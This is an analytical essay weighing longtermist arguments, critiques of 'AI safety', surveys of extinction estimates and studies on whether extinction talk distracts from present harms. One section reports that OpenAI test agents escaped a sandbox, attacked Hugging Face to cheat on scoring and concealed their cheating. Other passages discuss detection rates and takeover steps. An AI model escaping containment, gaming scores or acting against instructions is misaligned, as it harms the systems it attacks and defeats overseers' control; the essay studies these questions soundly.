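A donor who counts only living people should prefer the extinction programme if it lowers the risk by more than about one in 82,000, which is the 100,000 people the donor could save instead divided by the 8.2 billion alive. For a donor who also counts 100 trillion future people, the threshold is about one in a billion. Longtermism changes the choice only when the reduction in risk lies between those thresholds.

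Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI fall in the range where the donors disagree. On those figures, $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, saving an expected 82,000 living people, while the same sum spent on nets would save about 250,000. But they chose the 0.1% risk to be very cautious, and report that experts tend to put it between 1% and 10%. If the risk is 1% and $1 billion still removes the same share of it, the money would save an expected 820,000 living people, more than three times as many as the nets. A donor with no interest in the far future could therefore agree with them just by accepting the lower end of the experts' range.

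This result still depends on the guess that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill made that guess when Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, was spending under $30 million a year on it. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since greatly expanded that work, so another $1 billion may achieve less.

Bostrom also considered people who care mainly about those who already exist or will exist anyway. For them, extinction would be bad because it would cut short the lives of everyone alive, about six billion people in 2003, by perhaps 40 years each. He thought such people should regard preventing extinction as very important but not as overriding all other concerns, since poverty, hunger and disease are disasters of roughly comparable size.

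He added that if there is even a 1% chance that some living people will survive long enough to enjoy a civilisation spread across the stars, extinction would deprive them of far more than 40 years. But they would also miss that civilisation if they died of old age first, so someone who cares only about living people can have a reason to want technology to advance quickly as well as safely.

### Objections to the estimates

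The longtermist calculation depends on giving a future life the same weight as a present one. Suppose instead that a life loses 1% of its value for every year before it begins. An endless future with 100 million new lives a year would then count for about 10 billion lives (100 million divided by 0.01). Reducing extinction risk by one in a million would be worth about 18,000 lives, counting people alive today as well, which is less than the programme that saves 100,000.

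Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount of this kind defeats their argument. They reply that almost no moral philosophers accept one. Economists are more divided. In the survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, only 38% of the specialists agreed that the discount should be zero.

The philosopher David Thorstad has raised a different problem, which is that people who survive this century will face more dangers in the next. Let *v* be the number of people who live in each century, and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. If *r* never changes, surviving the present danger leads to an expected total of *v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r* lives. Cutting this century's risk by *d* therefore adds an expected *d* × *v*/*r* lives.

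With 10 billion people a century and a 10% risk in each, *v*/*r* is 100 billion, a thousandth of 100 trillion. A cut of one in a million is then worth 100,000 lives, as many as the other programme saves. Removing this century's risk would be worth *v*, or one century's people. The argument is awkward for longtermists because the more dangerous they think the world will always be, the less any given cut in the risk now is worth.

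They can reply that the danger is temporary. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that people will bring the risk close to zero and 100 trillion of them will go on to live, that possibility alone adds a trillion expected lives. Cutting the risk by one in a million is then again worth more, at about a million lives. The disagreement is then about whether the chance of such a safe future is 1% or far lower. Neither objection much affects the case based on people now alive, because they will not live to face the risks of later centuries.

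Some philosophers also deny that failing to create a happy person is bad for anybody. If they are right, the sum should not include the 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill point out that this would weaken the case against extinction but not all of longtermism. An AI that seized power might fill the galaxy with conscious beings, and people could still have reason to make those beings' lives go well. So a longtermist need not think that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves.

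Another worry is about tiny probabilities. Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, but a donor who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply that society's chances of preventing a catastrophe are not so small, and that it is reasonable for cyclists to wear helmets even against a one-in-a-million risk of death.

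The answer works less well for individual donors. If $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by one in 10 billion. But this small effect doesn't show that the donor must be a longtermist, since $10,000 also buys fewer bed nets than $1 billion does.

Greaves and MacAskill also take seriously the objection that nobody knows what will help the distant future. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without suspecting how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the evidence they have, and that work meant to make AI safer is more likely to succeed than to backfire. A donor concerned only with living people also needs the second claim to justify funding that work.

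### Gebru and the pause letter

Critics outside academic philosophy have mostly objected to how longtermists use these arguments. In November 2022 Gebru published an essay in *Wired* whose headline said effective altruism was pushing a dangerous brand of "AI safety". Four months later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited a paper on large language models by Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others, and they objected.

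Gebru and her co-authors responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter in a statement published by her research institute (DAIR, 2023). It called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm, and described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation broadly in favour of posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. It said the letter neglected the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It also objected to language that makes AI sound like a person, because such language shifts responsibility from companies to their products.

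Mitchell put the complaint more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, including the Musk Foundation, a major donor.

The criticism of the letter's priorities doesn't depend on the claim about longtermism. People frightened for their own children could also have neglected exploited workers in such a letter, and a longtermist could have mentioned them. The charge of neglect is also a little too strong, because the letter recommended watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, which addresses one of the three harms. DAIR agreed with that recommendation.

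More than 2,000 people had signed, and Gebru and her co-authors were dismayed to see so many computing professionals among them. Some may have absorbed longtermist ideas without noticing, while others may have just thought that companies were moving too fast. Their reasons can't be inferred from their signatures.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres made a much larger historical claim about seven beliefs and movements, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. "Rationalism" here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason.

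In the Truthdig article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym was convenient because the same people kept appearing in several of the movements it covers. Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism and had close ties to both rationalists and effective altruists.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument, which begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist behind modern eugenics. His followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres connect all seven beliefs to it. They say the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the communities that hold these beliefs, and give the preoccupation with IQ as one sign.

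They claim that billionaires who hold these beliefs, or share the same vision of the future, helped start the race to build AGI by contributing tens of billions of dollars. They also regard the promised AI paradise and the feared AI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

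Even if the history is right in every detail, the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Galton also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and a hospital that uses them to compare treatments is not practising eugenics. A belief's history can be a good reason to re-examine it. If people who fear superintelligence have inherited the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have in ever greater amounts, they should check whether the idea is sound. To find out, they would need to study minds and machines rather than Galton's motives.

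Discrimination in these communities today, where there is evidence of it, would deserve criticism whatever their intellectual origins. Gebru and Torres also object that nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do any task. Dobbe makes the same objection without mentioning eugenics.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objects mainly to grouping the seven TESCREAL beliefs together. Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

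Brennan's main example also weakens the case that TESCREAL explains "AI safety". Gebru and Torres apply the term to both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay would cost lives. If they share these beliefs but only one of them fears extinction, something else must account for the fear.

Brennan sees this as a disagreement about facts. On her account, people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, people who don't worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is a fair description of people who think they can substantially reduce a large risk, but it doesn't hold for everyone. Two donors can agree that a programme lowers the risk by one in a million and still disagree about whether to fund it, because only one of them counts future people.

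Brennan is more convincing in denying that many people have organised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance, since those who worry about advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100. Brennan also defends a milder concern for the future. Most of the people whom climate change will harm don't exist yet, and hardly anyone thinks that makes pollution acceptable. Gebru, Torres and most other critics of strong longtermism could agree with this.

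### AlgorithmWatch's objections

In AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper, Loi and colleagues accept that future individuals matter and that people today should take steps to leave them a decent world. But they object to the "moral mathematics" that longtermists have added to that view.

One of their complaints is about technological determinism. If everyone assumes that AGI is coming, they argue, the debate turns to how to align it, and citizens never get to decide whether they want it. This describes some executives well, but not the people who fear extinction most. Yudkowsky and the pause letter called on people to stop, which would make no sense coming from people who thought AGI was inevitable.

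Loi and colleagues also argue that the arithmetic only looks neutral. They say a method that relies on sums will favour work against extinction, because extinction is easy to quantify and dignity and justice are not. Greaves and MacAskill had tried to answer such objections without assuming utilitarianism. They argued that people ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the choice breaks no serious moral rule. They denied that their argument could justify atrocities for the sake of the future.

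Loi and colleagues reply that this still treats people as bearers of value and not as ends in themselves. But someone who rejects all such calculations can also oppose extinction. A company that knowingly exposes eight billion people to a risk of death without asking them arguably violates their rights, even if no more children would ever be born.

Another objection is that longtermists may neglect dangers that are hard to model. Human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists neglect this danger because it involves more steps than an AI escaping control, though they say the suspicion needs empirical research. A longtermist could accept the point and give money to human rights groups, so this is more an objection to how longtermists set priorities than to caring about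 the far future.

Loi and colleagues think these priorities suit AI companies because a distant superintelligence doesn't threaten this year's profits. The argument is weaker when concern about superintelligence leads a company to stop training its best models, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

Their most damaging criticism is that the probability of extinction comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened, so it can't be checked by repeated trials, as the chance of heads can by tossing a coin many times. Yet even a 1% chance, multiplied by an almost endless number of future people, outweighs any present concern.

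Greaves and MacAskill show how much depends on such opinions. In one of their examples, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and spending $1 billion reduces that chance by only 0.001% of itself. With 100 trillion future people, each $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on the nets. They call that combination of views unreasonable but concede that the issue is contentious.

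A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the danger were negligible. Dropping longtermism gives people more reason to ask where the estimates come from, because someone who counts only living people needs a much larger cut in risk to justify the same spending.

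## Are the extinction risks speculative and the present harms documented?

Critics of "AI safety" may contrast speculative risks with documented harms, but both adjectives are ambiguous. A risk may be "speculative" because the harm hasn't happened yet, or because there is little reason to expect it. If engineers find a widening crack in a dam, they have reason to expect a flood even though it hasn't happened yet.

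"Documented" can mean that someone has recorded a harm, shown that AI caused it, or measured how common it is. A hospital might have detailed records of a patient's death without knowing whether its triage software contributed.

The evidence for an AI harm can be of three kinds:

- Observed harm: somebody has already suffered it.
- Observed mechanism: nobody has suffered the harm yet, but people have seen a process that could lead to it, either in a test or in a smaller incident.
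- Inference: people have seen neither the harm nor the whole process, and argue for both from theory or from the behaviour of weaker systems.

If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to document it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that research has to instead test the mechanisms and intermediate steps that could lead to extinction. The table sorts six cases by the evidence for them.

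| Case | Kind of evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after face recognition | Observed harm | How many there are |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Observed harm | Whether the chatbot caused them |
| AI-made sexual images | Observed harm | How many victims there are |
| Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations | Observed harm | How much of the gap is due to AI |
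| Attacks by AI agents against instructions | Observed harm to the target, and an observed mechanism for something worse | Whether more capable agents would do far more damage |
| Human extinction | Inference | Whether, how and when it could happen |

### Present harms

Face recognition provides some of the clearest cases. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to footage from a shop. By early 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number is probably higher, since police don't always disclose that they used the software.

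The cause of harm is also clear with fake sexual images, because the images are themselves the harm. In 2024 a youth court in Spain sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation for making and sharing fake nude pictures of girls they knew.

Deaths linked to chatbots are harder to classify. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. The death and the conversations are documented, but the lawsuit gives only one side's account of what caused the death.

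Statistics on jobs show a clear gap in employment, but economists dispute its cause. Economists at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. They compared workers within the same firms to rule out trouble at particular employers as the cause. Other economists suspect that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain much of the gap, since both hit software companies at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

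Cybercrime losses are also hard to attribute to AI. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. That total includes a lot of fraud that didn't require AI.

Critics are therefore right that people are already being harmed, but "documented" covers everything from a proven wrongful arrest to a disputed correlation.

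### The agent incidents of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them. The researchers running the test didn't know it was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

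Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. The immediate victims were companies whose systems the agents entered, with no known harm to ordinary people.

Researchers who fear extinction have long predicted that a system given a goal might break rules to reach it, and they see the attack, in which hundreds of agents did so together, as an observed case. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that this worries them because agents can do more harm in this way as people give them more responsibility. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the newspaper that people already delegate life-or-death decisions in war to AI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control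 "in the very near term".

The Breakthrough Journal essay attributes the attack to poor training and security. During training, agents that cheated without being caught had received rewards, which taught them to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a badly secured sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them). It had also switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The agents attacked with tactics that human hackers have used for decades.

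Both sides could accept this account of the causes. *Concrete Problems* describes much the same fault, training that accidentally rewards the wrong behaviour, in its example of a cleaning robot that disables its own vision. The two sides disagree about how hard the fault is to fix. The sceptics' reading will look right if better sandboxes and more careful rewards end such incidents, and much weaker if similar incidents continue despite serious efforts to prevent them.

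Getting from these incidents to extinction takes several further steps:

1. More capable agents will still act against instructions, despite better training.
2. Some of them will gain enough money, computing power or control of machinery to do enormous damage.
3. People will fail to notice or stop them in time.
4. The damage will kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without power.

The Hugging Face attack is fairly good evidence that agents can act against instructions on a large scale, and that the people in charge may not notice. It provides very little evidence about whether agents could gain that much power, and almost none about whether humanity would fail to recover, which are the contested parts of the inference.

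*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests measuring some of these steps separately. Let *d* be the chance that people detect a dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, *i* the chance that they then stop it, and *r* the chance that society recovers if they don't stop it. If every episode that people fail to stop causes a serious disruption, the chance that an episode ends in permanent loss is (1 − *d* × *i*) × (1 − *r*).

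Suppose the detection rate *d* and the intervention rate *i* are both 90%. People then fail to stop 19% of dangerous episodes. If society recovers from 99.9% of the resulting disruptions, about one episode in 5,000 ends in permanent loss. If it recovers from only 90%, about one in 50 does. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people can agree about every detail of the Hugging Face attack and still give estimates of doom that differ by a factor of 100. Companies can measure detection and intervention in tests, but nobody has tested recovery from a disruption on that scale. Any of the three rates could also change as agents become more capable.

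### What surveys of researchers find

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

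In one question, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the 1,489 answers to this question and two variants of it, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

People often simplify this result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the question also covered outcomes in which everyone survives but has no say over the future, so the figure for extinction alone could be much lower.

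The median doubled in a year, from 5% in 2023 to 10%. The mean rose much less from its 2023 level, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports as 16.2%. People like to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

People who are frightened of AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were offered money. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

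That last check is persuasive, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote their view of it. It can't rule out every kind of bias, though, and the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. As a rough comparison with a sample of people who selected themselves by interest in the subject, the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, in answer to a slightly different question.

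The 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. It also predates the agent incidents. A Cybernews survey from 1–9 October 2026, described in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, came after them but reached only 103 researchers. Just over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. The two surveys' samples and questions differ too much to show whether opinion has changed. The most common answer to Cybernews's question about the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use by people, given by 37.9%.

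AI Impacts' respondents were also more worried about false information and manipulation than about a machine takeover. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said it of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the 10% median, since researchers can think extinction is possible and still worry more about other risks.

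Seventy-two per cent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, and Alexander cites this figure as evidence that experts outside the companies are worried. But in the paper on the 2023 round, Katja Grace and her co-authors describe AI safety research as research to minimise risks from AI systems. That description is close to the Safety Conception, so a researcher worried only about deepfakes could also have wanted more of it.

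The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. From 19 May to 10 June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
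|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom row is easy to confuse with AI Impacts' median. It is the probability, given rapid progress, of an outcome with at least about 800 million deaths, though not necessarily extinction. AI Impacts' question didn't specify how fast AI would progress, and it included disempowerment even if nobody died. The panel also answered before the attack on Hugging Face.

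### Why a 10% estimate isn't a measurement

Loi and colleagues object that nobody can check the chance of extinction by repeated trials, and their objection applies to all these figures. A researcher who answers 10% is stating a degree of belief, not an observed frequency.

Such answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. The same AI Impacts survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could take over every occupation. Respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. If changing a few words can move a forecast by 56 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction shouldn't carry much weight.

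Estimates by individuals are often hard to compare because they cover different periods or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares three from 2026. Evan Hubinger says "more than 10%" within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams expects a slowdown, he could be less worried overall than Irving. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people also mean different things by "doom".

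*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that testing forecasters on questions that resolve soon may not help much in judging their forecasts of extinction. Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters at 1%.

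The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours of work, they mostly understood one another's arguments but hardly changed their views. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that might bring the two groups' estimates closer. The best one it found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 25 points by only one point.

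Both groups agreed that it would be a warning sign if an independent body such as METR concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance. The attack on Hugging Face is a step in that direction, but the agents broke in to cheat in a test and did not show that they could survive by themselves.

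Much of the two groups' disagreement was also about when the danger would arrive, and their estimates were closer for the next 1,000 years than for 2100. Over the longer period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as halving the population, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Estimates like these can refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried. They can't establish that the risk is 10% rather than 1%.

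### Could AI kill everyone?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, offer a reason to think the probability is very low. They wrote soon after the 2023 extinction statement, and they accept that flawed AI could kill millions of people and that extinction isn't impossible. But they argue that one species drives another extinct in only three ways, and that none of them applies to AI as it stands:

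- It competes for resources. People supply AI with electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive.
- It hunts or consumes the other species. AI has no means of doing this unless governments give it control of weapons of mass destruction.
- It changes the climate or habitat. The carbon emissions of AI are small compared with those of construction or transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

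AI could operate without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Robotics is improving much more slowly than software, so Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time. Each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger coming and intervene.

The argument from dependence is good evidence that AI couldn't replace humanity this year. It is weaker as a prediction, because it assumes that an AI would understand its dependence and care about its own survival. The essay also cites the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to wipe out about three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this to show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives. But the example also weakens their argument, because the plants had neither a plan nor hostility, and an AI might not need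 either to do great harm.

Checkpoints help only if people notice them and are willing to stop. OpenAI's researchers missed an attack by hundreds of their own agents, and competing companies have reasons to keep going. Fast progress would also leave less time between checkpoints. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes that strict speed limits apply to AI progress and that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

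Richards and colleagues also infer what AI researchers believe from what they do. They argue that researchers who found extinction plausible would want to stop all AI research or put it under the kind of controls governments apply to nuclear weapons, and that most researchers, since they carry on, must think extinction is a distant possibility. This was a fair point in 2023, but opinion is now more divided. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said a slower pace would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said a faster one. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. People can also stay in a job they consider dangerous because they think they make it safer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced it.

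The Breakthrough Journal's essay, by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, argues instead that the idea of misalignment is incoherent. People call a model misaligned when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon, and also when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. The essay also argues that humans have no single will for a model to be aligned with, since some governments want AI that kills people and others don't.

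Loose usage is a problem, but most researchers would call the bioweapon case misuse. Judging the hacking case doesn't require agreement about human values, because OpenAI's agents did what it had told them not to do.

The essay makes a stronger case when it says that every prominent incident involved models in training or testing, often under conditions meant to push them to their limits. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products with reasonable safeguards. That is a good reason not to treat a simulated blackmail attempt as a forecast of what a customer's chatbot will do. It is less reassuring about the companies' most capable systems, which spend months in training before they are sold. An incident that harms people outside the test is also more than a test result.

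The essay's last complaint is that extinction is the wrong standard. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which looked for ways AI could kill everyone. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though a war might still kill hundreds of millions or even billions. It thought an AI could do it by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The Breakthrough Journal asks why an AI that could take over factories to make the gases couldn't make more warheads. Gases might be easier to hide, because inspectors track uranium and plutonium closely, but such scenarios still depend heavily on what the writer assumes the AI can do.

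Vermeer (2025) likewise argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the species would be harder than many people assume. Eight billion people are spread across almost every climate, and some would probably survive most disasters. This makes extinction in the strict sense less likely, but it does little to rule out permanent disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive.

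The forecasters considered smaller disasters much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the general public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires superintelligence.

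## Does talk of extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

Critics who think so worry mostly that regulators will be distracted. In the 2023 Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of Gebru's institute DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote that AI companies justify their warnings with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They said the technology already contributes to wrongful arrests, wage theft, and discrimination in housing and health care. Bender was blunter in a tweet quoted by CJR, a magazine about journalism, saying that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" so that nobody notices their data theft and energy use.

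*Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from the same year, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial ended by calling for "serious discussion about actual risks", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it.

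Few critics explain how talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Richards and colleagues do, in their essay doubting that AI could kill everyone. They argue that institutions, like people, have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. Both points are true, but they don't show which topics would lose attention. Interest in extinction could displace interest in tax policy or football, or it could lead people to read more about AI in general, including the harms it already causes.

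The distraction claim covers at least four things that could happen independently:

1. **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. **Press coverage.** Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms.
3. **Research money.** Funders pay for work on extinction instead of work on present harms.
4. **Legislative time.** Politicians and regulators spend time on extinction that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.

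Researchers have good experimental evidence only on public concern. On the other three, good evidence is missing in both directions.

### Public concern

The best evidence comes from three online experiments in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people in 2024, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

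Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In Study 3, 4,800 Americans answered using all three measures.

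The table shows how reading headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference that large if the headlines had no effect, allowing for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
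| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
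| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nearly all the ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, and in Study 1 the rise was statistically significant. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

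The exception is the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 found no fall. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that a real fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, so the Study 2 result could still be partly true of Britain.

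Concern about present harms also stayed high. In Study 3, people in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally, so ratings like these are probably a rough guide to what people think.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The word "automatically" is a sensible qualification, because the experiments measured people's beliefs just after they had read five headlines, not after months of news. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary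 committees have limited time for hearings. The experiments did not test whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms such as biased lending.

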